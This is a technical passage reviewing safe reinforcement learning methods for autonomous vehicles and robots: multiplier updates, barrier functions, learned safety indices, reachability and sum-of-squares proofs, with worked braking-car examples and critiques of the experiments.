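The parts of this design also work separately. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* combines a safety index and a state-dependent multiplier with PPO and learns the multiplier as a kind of value function.

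### Multipliers that overshoot

Ma and colleagues found that Feasible Actor-Critic still oscillated, as methods with a single multiplier do, and that it was sensitive to how they updated the multiplier network. They reduced the problem by updating this network less often than the policy and by starting to train it only once the cost was close to its limit.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the oscillation to a delay. The multiplier rises only after the policy has violated the constraint, and it keeps rising until the policy has fully responded. By then the multiplier is too high, so the policy becomes overcautious and the multiplier falls too far.

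Using a network to represent the multipliers makes this worse. When the network learns a high multiplier for one dangerous state, it also raises the multipliers of similar states that are safe. When the policy learns to avoid a dangerous region, that region becomes rare in the training data, and the network may stop outputting the penalty that kept the policy away. Gradient steps also do not change each λ(s) by the intended amount, because every network parameter affects many states.

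Zhang and colleagues propose an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a penalty on the square of the violation, with weight ρ/2. This penalty acts on the policy at once and does not have to wait for the multiplier. They then calculate a target for each state:

λ_target(s) = max{λ(s) + ρ × (constraint value in s), 0}

The network learns these targets by regression, as a critic does. The table shows the effect of the penalty for the braking car at 54 m, when the multiplier starts at 0 and both methods use a step of ρ = 10. It lists how hard the car brakes after each optimisation of its action. The correct value is 1.65 m/s².

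| Round | Ordinary Lagrangian | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.64 |

A smaller step would also stop the ordinary method from oscillating in this example, but it would take many more rounds. In real training the policy never fully adapts between updates, so the right step size is harder to find.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions and report that a version based on soft actor-critic outperforms earlier methods on both safety and return. They constrain all the violations that follow from a state rather than the next change in a safety index. Still, the target needs only a constraint value for each state, so the safe set actor-critic should be able to use the same update.

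### An earlier method with a vehicle model

Several of the same researchers had already trained a driving policy under a similar condition, but with equations for the traffic. Ma, Chen and colleagues, in *Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (2021), do not add a speed term to the safety specification. They keep a function h that is at or below zero in safe states, such as the minimum distance minus the actual distance, and look m steps ahead:

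h(s after m steps) ≤ (1 − α)ᵐ h(s)

Here m is the relative degree of h, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining gap the car may use up per step. They prove that a prediction of fewer than m steps is useless for training, because the present action does not affect h within those steps and the gradient of the constraint is therefore zero.

Choosing α raises the same difficulty as choosing k. With m = 2, h = 5 − d and α = 0.1, the braking car may use up 19 per cent of its gap to the 5 m line in two steps. At 8 m/s it covers 1.6 m in that time, so the condition does not limit a car at constant speed until it is 13.4 m from the lorry, but the car needs 15.7 m to stop in time. The car can obey the condition at all speeds up to 15 m/s only if α is no more than about 0.02. At 8 m/s the condition then takes effect at about 45 m, close to the 47 m that the safety index requires with k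 = 5.

To update the policy, the method predicts the car's motion with a vehicle model and assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and either go straight or turn with a fixed radius. It approximates the objective and the constraints as linear functions of the policy's parameters, then searches for the best small change that satisfies the constraints. If no small change satisfies them, it takes a recovery step that only reduces the violation.

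Frequent recovery steps slow learning, so an adaptive version loosens the condition by raising α when violations exceed a tolerance. This can help when the condition is so strict that the optimiser rarely finds a permitted update. For the braking car it would be a mistake, because a higher α delays braking.

Ma and colleagues tested both versions at a simulated intersection of two six-lane roads, where the car had to follow a set path without hitting other vehicles or the road edge. They measured how much the car violated the distance limits, averaged over episodes during training.

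| Method | Average violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition, adaptive α | 0.169 | −1.052 |
| Barrier condition, fixed α | 0.374 | −0.769 |
| Distance limits on each of 10 predicted steps | 0.493 | −0.785 |
| CPO | 0.646 | −0.735 |

The paper's headline reduction in violations, up to 73.83 per cent, is for the adaptive version compared with CPO, which has no vehicle model. Compared with the other model-based method, the fixed version reduced violations by about 24 per cent and the adaptive version by about 66 per cent. The adaptive version also had the lowest return. Both barrier versions reached the same levels of return as the ten-step method with fewer interactions, by an average factor of 3.36.

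The researchers also ran the policy on a real Changan CS55 at a two-lane intersection. The other vehicles existed only in a simulation linked to the car. In nine scenarios, the car avoided them by slowing down, stopping, accelerating or steering around them. This shows that the policy can run on a real vehicle, but nine scenarios are far too few to measure how often it would fail.

Some violations remained, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the approximations in the policy update. They also describe their simple model of other drivers as a weakness. The safe set actor-critic needs no such model, but it has to learn from experience what the earlier method could predict with one.

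### What the proof assumes and what training delivers

Ma and colleagues state as a proposition that if every control safe set is non-empty and a policy satisfies the constraint everywhere, a car that starts with φ ≤ 0 and φ0 ≤ 0 never violates the specification. The proposition applies the forward invariance argument to a learned policy, and it is correct as long as "everywhere" includes every state the car reaches.

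The paper's constraint covers only possible starting states, which may be too few. Suppose every drive starts between 60 and 100 m from the lorry at 8 m/s. A policy that never brakes satisfies the constraint in all of these states, but the car still hits the lorry. Training partly closes this gap because the stored steps also include states from later in each drive, but states the car has never visited still don't influence the policy.

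Ma and colleagues rely on the design rule of the implicit safe set algorithm to keep the control safe sets non-empty. The method therefore depends on known limits on speed and acceleration, but not on equations of motion. The other requirement, a policy that satisfies every constraint, is harder to meet.

A multiplier network has far fewer parameters than there are states, so states must share parameters. Its training stops when the constraint values, weighted by their influence on the parameters, balance out over the samples, even if some are still positive and therefore violated. In the extreme case, a network that could not distinguish 54 m from 60 m would give both states the same multiplier. With u = 0 in both, the constraint values would average −1.6, which would hold the multiplier at zero and leave the violation at 54 m in place. Real networks can distinguish these two states, but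 they may fail to distinguish similar traffic situations that require different responses.

The policy loss averages Qc over the policy's random actions. For the braking car, g is linear in u, so a policy whose braking at 54 m averages 1.65 m/s² meets the constraint on average, while about half of its actions violate it. If the actions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², the average has to be about 1.96 m/s² for 999 in 1,000 actions to comply. A designer can remove the randomness after training by always using the average action, but the car needs it during training to explore. Random traffic has a similar effect because the critic learns the average change in the index. Ma and colleagues avoid this case by assuming deterministic motion.

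**Errors in the critic.** Suppose Qc is always 0.1 too low and the car brakes only as much as the critic seems to require. With η = 0.2, the index settles at 0.1 and the car stops 6.9 m from the lorry, 10 cm closer than intended. The paper's definition of the control safe set requires a positive η, but Ma and colleagues set it to 0 in their experiments. Nothing then offsets the error, and the index rises by 0.1 at every step. A car that starts at 55 m and 8 m/s slows less and less and hits the lorry at about 1.5 m/s. This is a worst case, because real errors vary from state to state and partly cancel out, but it suggests that η should be larger than the critic's expected error.

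The convergence theorem shows that training reaches a local saddle point, where no small change to the policy improves the Lagrangian and no small change to the multipliers raises it. A policy that always stops behind the lorry could be such a point even if overtaking would earn much more reward, because every policy in between might do worse than both. The paper's introduction describes the theorem as a proof that training reaches the optimal safe policy, whereas filters find only locally optimal actions. That claim of optimality is too strong, though a policy trained on whole drives may well do better than a filter.

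The proof assumes that the critics, policy and multipliers learn at very different speeds. The critics must learn fastest, so that their predictions are accurate for the current policy, and the multipliers slowest, so that the policy can adapt to them. The text and the proof follow this order, but the formal assumption about learning rates reverses it for the policy and the multipliers. This is probably another misprint, since in the experiments the policy is updated four times as often as the multiplier network.

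Whether the policy or the multiplier network learns faster depends on their learning rates as well as how often each is updated. In the settings for *Feasible Actor-Critic*, the multiplier network started with the higher learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵ per update against 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the policy, and was slower overall only because it was updated a third as often. Both rates then fell, to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the network and 10⁻⁶ for the policy. By the end of training, the network was therefore changing faster than the policy despite its less frequent updates, which the proof rules out.

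## A left turn at an intersection

A car turning left has to cross oncoming traffic while tracking several moving vehicles, and braking is not always the right response. In 2021, Ma and colleagues used this manoeuvre to test the safe set actor-critic on driving. They trained the policy network in a simulated copy of a real intersection, then ran it on a vehicle controller.

### The intersection and the task

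At the real intersection, in eastern China, an eight-lane road crosses a four-lane one. Guan, Ren and colleagues (2021) had tested another driving system there, and many details of the set-up come from their paper, *Integrated Decision and Control*. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, supplies the other vehicles. The ego vehicle arrives from the south and follows a planned path to the western exit.

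In Guan and colleagues' version, the policy observes 41 numbers. Six describe the ego vehicle's position (two numbers), forward speed, sideways speed, heading and turning rate. Three measure how far the vehicle is from its planned path, heading and speed. The other 32 are the positions, speeds and headings of eight surrounding vehicles. For a left turn, these are two vehicles on each of four routes: south to west, south to north, north to south and north to west. The observation would therefore omit a car that ran a red light on the east–west road.

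The policy chooses a steering angle and an acceleration between −3.0 and 1.5 m/s². The reward measures only how well and how smoothly the car follows its path. In their earlier model-based paper, Ma and colleagues give the weights for a similar task. At each step, the car loses:

0.05(v − v_target)² + 0.8Δy² + 30Δψ² + 0.02ω² + 5δ² + 0.05a²

Here Δy is the sideways distance from the path, Δψ is the heading error in radians, ω is the turning rate, δ is the steering angle and a is the acceleration. Driving 2 m/s too slowly reduces the reward by 0.2 per step, as much as being half a metre off the path. If the target speed is 8 m/s, the penalty for a stationary car is 3.2 per step, or 160 over five seconds. The formula strongly encourages the car to keep moving and contains no penalty for a collision, so only the constraints give the car a reason to wait.

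### Two circles for each vehicle

The distance between two rectangles is awkward to calculate, so Guan and colleagues represent each vehicle by two circles with a radius of 2.5 m, one towards the front and one towards the rear. No circle of the ego vehicle may overlap a circle of another vehicle. This gives four constraints per surrounding vehicle, each requiring at least 5 m between two centres. With eight vehicles there are 32 constraints, and the multiplier network has one output for each.

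Everything the index needs follows from the observation. If the middle of a car is at (x, y), its heading is ψ and its circle centres lie a distance l ahead of and behind the middle, the centres are at:

(x ± l cos ψ, y ± l sin ψ)

Let p be the vector from one of the ego vehicle's centres to one of the other vehicle's, and let w be the difference between their velocities. Then:

d = |p|

ḋ = p · w / d

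The dot product gives the part of the relative motion along the line between the centres. Neither formula requires a model of how the car responds to its controls.

Suppose the ego vehicle's front circle is moving north at 4 m/s. An oncoming car's front circle is 12 m farther north and 9 m to the west, moving south at 8 m/s. The centres are 15 m apart. The relative speed is 12 m/s, and 12/15 of it is along the line between the centres, so the distance between them is shrinking at 9.6 m/s.

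With the braking car's index, φ = 7 − d + 6v, this state has a value of 7 − 15 + 57.6 = 49.6. If the ego vehicle stopped, the index would still be 30.4, even though the oncoming car would pass 9 m away. For a stationary ego vehicle, the index would have risen above zero when the oncoming car was about 54 m away, and only reversing could have prevented this. An index designed for stopping behind a lorry is therefore poorly suited to traffic that will pass to one side.

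### A speed weight that is too small for a car

The settings that Ma and colleagues list for their index are n = 2, k = 1, σ = 0.04 and η = 0. With a minimum distance of 5 m, this gives:

φ(s) = 25.04 − d² − ḋ

In the example with the oncoming car, this index is about −190, so it raises no false alarm. But with a stopped vehicle ahead, it reaches zero far too late. At 8 m/s, it does so only when the centres are 5.75 m apart, whereas the car must start braking at 15.7 m to stop at the 5 m limit. Full braking can keep this index from rising above zero only at closing speeds below about 0.3 m/s.

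The settings make more sense in Safety Gym, where a hazard can be 0.15 m in size. If Ma and colleagues also used them for the car, most control safe sets near the boundary were empty, and the proof of forward invariance does not cover the driving results. The policy may still have learned to drive safely, but the test results would be the only evidence of that.

### How often the car still violated a constraint

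Ma and colleagues compared their method with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which applies a Lagrange multiplier to trust-region policy optimisation. All three limit an average cost. The comparison consists mainly of training curves, from which they conclude that their method is safer. Its cost rate, the share of time steps with a violation, was still about 0.5 per cent.

Two related experiments tested other learning methods in this kind of traffic. Guan and colleagues simulated 100 crossings of a six-lane intersection with each of three methods. One was soft actor-critic, which the safe set actor-critic extends. Its reward was 100 for a safe crossing and −100 for a collision.

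| Method | Collisions | Red lights ignored | Average time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 31 | 17 | 6.7 s |
| Rule-based planner | 0 | 0 | 24.4 s |
| Guan and colleagues' method | 0 | 0 | 7.9 s |

A large penalty for collisions was not enough. Guan and colleagues' method did much better, but it used a vehicle model and a filter that corrected the policy's commands.

The other experiment is in the earlier model-based paper by Ma and colleagues, where CPO had an average violation of 0.646 during training. The unit is square metres because the measure adds up the shortfalls in squared distance. If this is an average per time step, it could mean that one pair of circles was 6.5 cm too close throughout, or about 70 cm too close for a tenth of the time. The average would be the same in both cases, though the second would be much more dangerous.

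The 0.5 per cent violation rate is just as hard to translate into accidents. With steps of 0.1 seconds, it means one violating step in every 20 seconds of driving. Suppose a turn takes eight seconds. About one turn in 25 contains a violation if each violation lasts one second, but two in five do if the simulation stops at the first violating step.

### Was the other driver at fault?

Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to simulated cars that drove into the ego vehicle after it had stopped. Such collisions are possible in SUMO. According to its documentation, the default traffic model is free of collisions, but software bugs, network problems or deliberate settings can still cause them. In *Safety*, a 2021 thread on the simulator's mailing list, Jakob adds that errors in the road geometry can cause collisions at junctions, for example when the program miscalculates where a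 vehicle should wait. The learning program, which controls the ego vehicle from outside the traffic model, may also stop it where the model does not account for a stopped car.

Guan and colleagues' results count somewhat against the explanation. Their rule-based planner often stopped and waited for others, yet no simulated car hit it in 100 crossings. A hundred crossings are too few to rule out a collision rate of 2 or 3 per cent, and the intersection had a different layout. Still, if simulated drivers regularly ran into stationary cars, the rule-based planner, which was the slowest method, should have been hit most often.

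Some violations may also have involved no contact, because the circles extend well beyond the cars. If two cars are 4.8 m long and 1.9 m wide, with circle centres 1.2 m ahead of and behind the middle, they need a gap of 3.1 m when side by side to satisfy the constraint. In neighbouring lanes 3.75 m wide, the gap is only 1.85 m. A car that pulls up 2.5 m behind the stopped ego vehicle is also slightly too close. If the cost counts overlapping circles, it may include some cars that merely stopped nearby. SUMO can also register a collision before two vehicles touch, depending on the minimum gap the user sets.

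Recording the ego vehicle's speed at each violation, and whether the vehicles touched, would largely answer this question. But a stopped car can still be at fault. A driver who begins a left turn, loses confidence and stops across the oncoming lane has caused the danger, even if the other car hits theirs. The driver decided to enter the intersection several seconds earlier, when a good policy should have waited.

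"Zero violation" therefore means less here than in the theory. The proposition behind the method rules out every violation, whoever causes it, but only if a permitted action always exists. A stationary car may have no permitted action when another vehicle is driving toward it. The experiment supports, at most, the claim that the trained car rarely causes a violation itself. That would be a useful property, but Ma and colleagues would have to define fault before anyone could test it.

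The car also violates the constraints early in training, because it has to learn from its own driving. "Zero violation" describes the trained policy, so the method does not make it safe to train on a public road.

### Running the network on a vehicle controller

A *hardware-in-the-loop test* connects a real piece of equipment to a simulation of everything around it. Here, the equipment was a controller made for an autonomous vehicle, and the car and traffic were simulated. The controller received observations from the simulation, ran the trained policy network and sent its commands back.

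Ma and colleagues present two scenes in which the policy manoeuvred the car around conflicting traffic without a collision, and a third in which a comparison policy collided. These three selected scenes illustrate what the policies can do, but they don't show how often each policy succeeds.

Such a test is most useful for checking that a network runs fast enough on a car's onboard computer. Guan and colleagues' policy needed less than 10 milliseconds per step on a laptop processor and less than 15 on an industrial computer in a car. Model predictive control, which solved the same problem again at every step, took about 1,000 milliseconds, ten times the length of the step.

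Guan and colleagues also went further than the controller test by driving a real car through the real intersection, although they simulated the surrounding vehicles and traffic lights for legal reasons. On one left turn, the car slowed down to pass behind a fast oncoming vehicle, then accelerated to pass in front of a slower one. All nine runs used both the trained policy and a safety filter, which checks five steps ahead and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. They included the filter because training checks only a finite sample of states, so the policy alone has no strict safety guarantee. The safe set actor-critic has the same limitation.

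### Noise in the sensors

Ma and colleagues imitated imperfect sensors by adding random errors to the observations at five levels, and examined the effect on the index. These are the lowest five of the seven levels Guan and colleagues used. The table gives the standard deviation of the errors for the surrounding vehicles. The last column gives the resulting error in closing speed for a vehicle crossing at 8 m/s, at right angles to the line between the centres.

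| Level | Position | Speed | Heading | Error in closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0° | 0 m/s |
| 1 | 0.05 m | 0.05 m/s | 1.4° | 0.20 m/s |
| 2 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m/s | 2.8° | 0.39 m/s |
| 3 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m/s | 4.2° | 0.59 m/s |
| 4 | 0.20 m | 0.20 m/s | 5.6° | 0.78 m/s |

How much this matters depends on the weights in the index. At level 4, the heading error alone shifts the braking car's index by 4.7 m, far more than the 0.2 m position error. An index with a large speed weight needs accurate headings as well as distances.

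In the squared-distance index with k = 1, position error matters more than heading error. At a distance of 10 m, a position error of 0.2 m changes d² by about 4, while the heading error changes the index by only 0.78. The margin σ = 0.04 hardly helps, since it adds only 4 mm to a minimum distance of 5 m. If the car used these settings, the error from even the lowest nonzero noise level would be more than ten times the margin.

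In the real-car test, Guan and colleagues found no significant change in steering, acceleration or stability up to noise level 3. With stronger noise, the steering commands varied more and the car swayed but remained stable. They tested a different policy, so this is only indirect evidence for the safe set actor-critic.

The artificial noise is also easier to handle than many real errors. Each artificial error is independent of the previous one, so the errors largely cancel out over a second or so. A badly calibrated sensor may place every vehicle 20 cm too far away for the whole drive. A camera may miss a motorcycle behind a lorry, and adding noise to the positions of known vehicles does not reproduce that. The controller test also excludes worn tyres, slow brakes and drivers who respond to the ego vehicle in ways the simulator does not model.

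### The same algorithm in Safety Gym

Ma and colleagues also trained the safe set actor-critic in four Safety Gym environments, with five random seeds in each. Here the trained policies did reach zero violations, while the average-cost methods did not. The result probably differs from the intersection because no simulated driver can run into the robot, and a robot that stops in a safe place stays safe.

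The method earned a lower reward in some tasks. Each constraint applies in every state, so the robot cannot save time by cutting across the edge of a hazard, as a policy that is allowed a small amount of constraint violation can.

The comparison with the implicit safe set algorithm is more informative because both methods use a safety index. Ma and colleagues describe the final performance of the safe set actor-critic as comparable to that of model-based methods. Unlike the implicit safe set algorithm, the actor-critic violates the constraint early in training, but its trained policy needs no simulator. This is an advantage for a car that must respond within a tenth of a second, provided that the training takes place in simulation.

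### Later work on similar driving tasks

No later driving test of the safe set actor-critic seems to have appeared through 2026, so the 2021 experiment remains the main evidence for the algorithm in traffic. An independent replication that counts real collisions separately would be valuable.

Most recent driving studies pursue similar goals with other methods. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2025) deals with multi-lane roads and requires the expected accumulated cost to be at most zero. If the cost can never be negative, this limit on an average is as strict as "zero violation", because the average total can be zero only if the cost is zero at practically every step.

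Leng and colleagues also object to methods that depend on safety functions written by hand, because such functions can be difficult to specify accurately. The left turn supports their objection, since neither of the two indexes suits both a stopped vehicle and one that will pass to one side. In 2023, *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* had already tested a learned safety function on several tasks, including driving, and reported almost no violations.

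## Learning the safety index together with the policy

Every method described so far begins with a safety index chosen by a person, and the left turn showed how much depends on this choice. In their joint synthesis paper (2021, revised 2022), Ma and colleagues let the training program adjust the index while the policy learns. They describe the method as the first that needs neither a known control law nor a valid index in advance.

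### How the index and the policy depend on each other

Without equations of motion, a program can only check whether an index is valid by driving the car, so the result depends on the policy. Suppose the braking car is moving at 15 m/s and its index is zero. With k = 6, a half-trained policy brakes at 2 m/s², and the index rises by 0.29 in one step. With k = 4, the index rises by 0.285 even though a perfect policy brakes at the full 3 m/s². The recorded violations are almost the same, but the first case requires more training and the second requires a different index.

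A bad index also makes it harder to train the policy. With k = 4, the penalty at this speed keeps growing until it outweighs the rest of the task. Earlier methods avoided this circular dependency by either starting from a valid index and training the policy, or starting from a given model or controller and fitting the index.

### A loss for the index

Ma and colleagues measure how far an index is from being valid:

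J(φ) = E[ max{g(s, u), 0} ]

As before, g is the amount by which an action breaks the control safe set condition. The action u comes from the best policy for the given index, and the average runs over sampled states. Negative values of g count as zero, so a state that meets the condition with a margin cannot offset a state with no permitted action. If the index is zero in every sampled state, with half the samples at 15 m/s and half at 8 m/s, the loss is 0.14 for k = 4 and zero for k = 6.

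The policy's loss is the Lagrangian. If a state has no permitted action, g stays positive there and λ(s) grows without limit. Ma and colleagues therefore cap the multipliers at λ_max, which must exceed the multiplier of every state that has a permitted action. The table shows the result for the braking car with k = 4, a reward of −u² and a cap of 20.

| State | g under the best policy | λ | λ × g |
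|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m, 8 m/s | −20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 39 m, 8 m/s | 0 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 67 m, 15 m/s | 0.285 | 20 (capped) | 5.7 |

Only the state without a permitted action contributes to the average of λ × g, which is 1.9, or 20 times the index loss of 0.095. In general, the Lagrangian equals λ_max × J(φ) minus the expected return. Ma and colleagues treat the return as a constant, so the program can improve the index by lowering the same Lagrangian it uses for the policy.

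The return is not quite constant, though. At 39 m, a slightly smaller k would let the car brake more gently and earn more reward. The index update multiplies λ by the gradient of g, so it includes this state even though λ × g is zero. Learning therefore favours an index that permits more driving, and validity takes priority only if the cap is high.

The loss can also fall without the index becoming valid. At 67 m and 15 m/s, lowering k from 4 to 3.98 reduces the index from 0 to −0.3, and it stays just below zero after a step of full braking. This removes the violation from the sample, but the same violation now occurs at 66.7 m. For a braking car in states where the index is well above zero, the gradient instead raises k. Whether k rises or falls overall therefore depends on which states the program samples.

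### Three updates at different speeds

Training has to solve three nested problems:

min over φ, max over λ, min over π of L(π, λ, φ)

The policy adapts to the current multipliers and index, the multipliers adapt to the policy's violations, and the index adapts to the violations that remain. The index has to change slowly because its loss assumes the policy is already optimal. Each change to the index also changes g for every stored step, so the critic that predicts g has to learn new values.

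Ma and colleagues update the critics at every gradient step and the other parts less often. The last two columns show each learning rate divided by its update interval.

| Part | Updated every | Rate per step at the start | Rate per step at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 3 steps | 10 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.33 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Multiplier network | 12 steps | 0.42 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.42 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Index | 24 steps | 0.33 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 × 10⁻⁶ |

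The convergence theorem requires the multipliers to learn much more slowly than the policy, and the index much more slowly than the multipliers. In practice, the index's learning rate starts almost as high as the multipliers', and the multipliers' rate ends slightly higher than the policy's. Even if the rates met the requirement, the theorem guarantees only a local optimum, where no small change to the index lowers the loss. Such an index may still leave some states without a permitted action.

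### Four indices in Safety Gym

The program learned the margin σ, the exponent n and the speed weight k in the formula σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ, which the implicit safe set algorithm also uses. Ma and colleagues trained it in six Safety Gym environments with five random seeds each. They compared it with the same learner using either of two fixed safety indices, plain distance or a hand-tuned formula. They also trained CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero.

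Only the learned index had zero violations in all six environments. None of the three average-cost methods eliminated violations in any environment, which Ma and colleagues again attribute to penalties that come too late. Plain distance had the worst safety record because the robot's controls barely affect the next distance. The hand-tuned index failed in the environments with larger hazards. The learned index reduced reward somewhat when the robot had to reach a goal, but not when it had to push a box.

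A further test added an index that satisfies Zhao and colleagues' design rule and measured how often each policy broke the control safe set condition. The number of violations settled near zero for the learned and verified indices but stayed above zero for the other two, even after training had converged.

Ma and colleagues also built a simpler environment with one hazard of radius 0.5 and simulated 100 random drives with each index. The tracking error measures how far the robot deviated from its intended heading and speed.

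| Index | σ | n | k | Drives that ran out of permitted actions | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | – |
| Hand-tuned | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 30% | 3.528 |
| Verified | 0.04 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 3.456 |
| Learned | 0.096 | 1.149 | 0.782 | 1% | 3.378 |

The hand-tuned and verified indices differ only in their margin, and the one with the larger margin is invalid. With n = 2, a larger margin moves the boundary farther from the hazard, where each centimetre of approach changes d² by more, so the robot has to brake harder to hold the index at zero. Widening the margin as a precaution would therefore make this index worse.

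The learned exponent n is close to 1, which probably matters more than the small change in k. For the braking car, the smallest workable k falls from about 1,500 at n = 2 to 5 at n = 1.

With every index except plain distance, the robot stayed out of the hazard in all 100 drives, so running out of permitted actions did not lead to a violation here. The learned index also tracked slightly better than the verified one. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the learned index has to work only in the states the learner visited, whereas the design rule covers every state. The index update also favours higher return, which may contribute.

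### The largest set that control can protect

The *largest controlled invariant set* contains every state from which some sequence of actions keeps the system within its specification forever. For the braking car, it consists of the states with d ≥ 5 + v²/6, since full braking stops the car in the shortest distance. No valid index can keep the system safe if it starts outside this set.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a method for computing the set. It assigns each state the worst value of φ0 that will occur from then on if the controller does everything possible to keep that value low. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on constraints in learning and control, write the condition for discrete steps as:

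F(s) = max{ φ0(s), min over u of F(s') }

The largest controlled invariant set is the set of states with F ≤ 0. At 54 m and 8 m/s, F is −38.3, so the car can brake to a stop 38.3 m before the 5 m line. At 10 m and 8 m/s, F is 5.7, and no control can prevent the collision.

The exact method solves this on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, the braking car's two variables need 10,000 grid points, and a four-variable state needs 100 million. The left-turn policy's 41 variables would need 10⁸², so exact computation is useful mainly for checking other methods on small problems.

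Ma and colleagues made this check in their one-hazard environment at three robot headings. The hand-tuned index's safe region (the states with φ ≤ 0) included some states from which a violation was inevitable. The learned index's safe region lay inside the largest set at all three headings.

This is good evidence that learning removed the most dangerous error, but it does not show that the index is valid. The braking car's index with k = 4 would pass the same check, even though it leaves the car with no permitted action at 15 m/s.

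The learned region was also smaller than the largest set, partly because three parameters cannot reproduce its shape. In the braking car example, for states up to 100 m from the lorry and up to 15 m/s, the index with k = 6 includes only 58 per cent of the area in which the car could stay safe. If the car had to turn into a side street 20 m before the lorry, it could safely reach the junction at 8 m/s, but the index would require it to slow to 2.2 m/s.

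A more flexible formula can close the gap. Yang and colleagues simulated a car that can brake at 10 m/s² and must not touch an obstacle. With an exponent of n = 0.5 and k = 0.23, the safe region of the index matched the largest set. The index is then zero when √d = 0.12 + 0.23v, so the required distance grows roughly with the square of speed, as stopping distance does. The joint synthesis program could in principle learn such an exponent, but its loss rewards validity on the samples and doesn't directly measure the size of the safe region.

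### From samples to proof

The evidence for the learned index comes from samples, and a hundred drives without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ma and colleagues also divided the states and actions of their small environment into a fine grid and tried every action in every state. The learner had visited almost none of the states that had no permitted action.

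This result covers only the visited states. If the braking car never exceeded 10 m/s in training, an index with k = 4 would have zero loss even though it fails at 15 m/s. Ma and colleagues think the one failed drive in 100 may have a similar cause, because the test environment produced states unlike those in training.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming*, replace the samples with an algebraic proof. They write down the conditions that a counterexample would have to meet, then show that no state can meet all of them. For the braking car in continuous time, a counterexample is a speed of at most 15 m/s at which the index does not fall even under full braking. With k = 6, it would have to satisfy:

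v − 18 ≥ 0 and 15 − v ≥ 0

Now consider this identity, which holds for every v:

⅓(v − 18) + ⅓(15 − v) + 1 = 0

If both brackets were zero or positive, the left-hand side would be at least 1, so no counterexample can exist. This one line of algebra covers infinitely many speeds. Suitable weights exist for any k above 5, the same bound as in the continuous-time design rule.

For more complicated systems, the identity contains an extra polynomial, and the proof holds if this polynomial is a sum of squares, because such a sum is never negative. The program replaces sines and cosines with new variables a and b, where a² + b² = 1, so that only polynomials remain. It then collects the coefficients of the extra polynomial in a matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares if certain determinants of this matrix are positive. The solver searches for the weights of the index and of the identity at the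 same time.

Zhao and colleagues allow only constant weights in the identity to keep the search manageable. The solver may therefore miss a valid index, but any index it finds is proven valid, apart from possible rounding errors.

They tested the method on simulated robot arms near a wall, with 1,000 random starting points for the solver.

| Joints | Time | Solver found an index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 s | 99.5% |
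| 6 | 0.20 s | 92.2% |
| 10 | 0.30 s | 91.6% |
| 14 | 0.42 s | 34.7% |

Every index that the solver found also passed the simulation tests. The sharp drop at 14 joints suggests that the search gets difficult well before computing time becomes a problem. Each control can raise or lower the index depending on the state, so a system with n controls may need up to 2ⁿ separate proofs. That is 4 for a car with steering but 16,384 for an arm with 14 joints. The arms in these tests were favourable cases because their joints were independent, so the number of proofs grew only in proportion to the number of joints.

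For a simple vehicle with four state variables, a top speed of 1 m/s and one fixed round obstacle, the solver took 0.066 seconds. The smallest k it found was 1.0001, and the theoretical minimum is 1, so the proof did not make the index noticeably more cautious than necessary.

Zhao and colleagues criticise joint synthesis because it reaches only local optima, and only under strong assumptions. The criticism is fair, but their own method needs exact equations of motion, a requirement that joint synthesis was designed to avoid. They leave systems without known equations to future work.

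### How the methods relate

The tutorial by Yang and colleagues defines two terms that are useful for comparing these approaches. A state is *initially feasible* if some policy can satisfy the learner's constraint now, and *endlessly feasible* if every policy that satisfies the constraint also leads only to states where it can be satisfied again. A good constraint makes the sets of initially and endlessly feasible states equal, so that satisfying it never leads the learner to a state where it can no longer be satisfied.

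In the tutorial's braking experiment, a constraint on distance alone over the next few steps failed this test because it allowed fast cars that were certain to crash later. A safety index with n = 2 and k = 5 also failed. Its parameters violated the design rule, so some cars that satisfied the condition at first later had no permitted actions left.

Yang and colleagues group the safety index with the control barrier function because both describe a set of states and keep the system inside it. Such methods can provide strict guarantees for small systems with known equations, but the set they protect may be much smaller than the largest possible safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability belongs to a second family, which summarizes the entire future from each state in one number. A neural network can learn that number for larger systems without a model of the system. In theory this recovers the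 largest safe set, but in practice the network's errors remove the guarantee.

Sum-of-squares synthesis belongs to the first family. Joint synthesis also uses an index from that family, with the same limited shape, but learns it from samples, which brings in the uncertainty of the second family. However, it works without a model and produces a formula with three parameters, which an engineer can inspect and test much more easily than a neural network. It would make sense to learn an index this way and then try to prove that it is valid for an approximate vehicle model, although how far the proof applied to the real vehicle would depend on the model's accuracy.

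Yang and colleagues consider finding the largest set in complex systems an open problem. Learned reachability functions often lack formal guarantees, and methods that add formal verification tend to have the same difficulty with large systems.

### When the vehicle changes

A proof that a safety index is valid applies only to the vehicle modeled in the proof. Suppose a heavy load reduces the braking car's maximum deceleration from 3.0 to 2.4 m/s². At 15 m/s, an index with k = 6 then rises by 0.05 per step even under full braking, so it is no longer valid.

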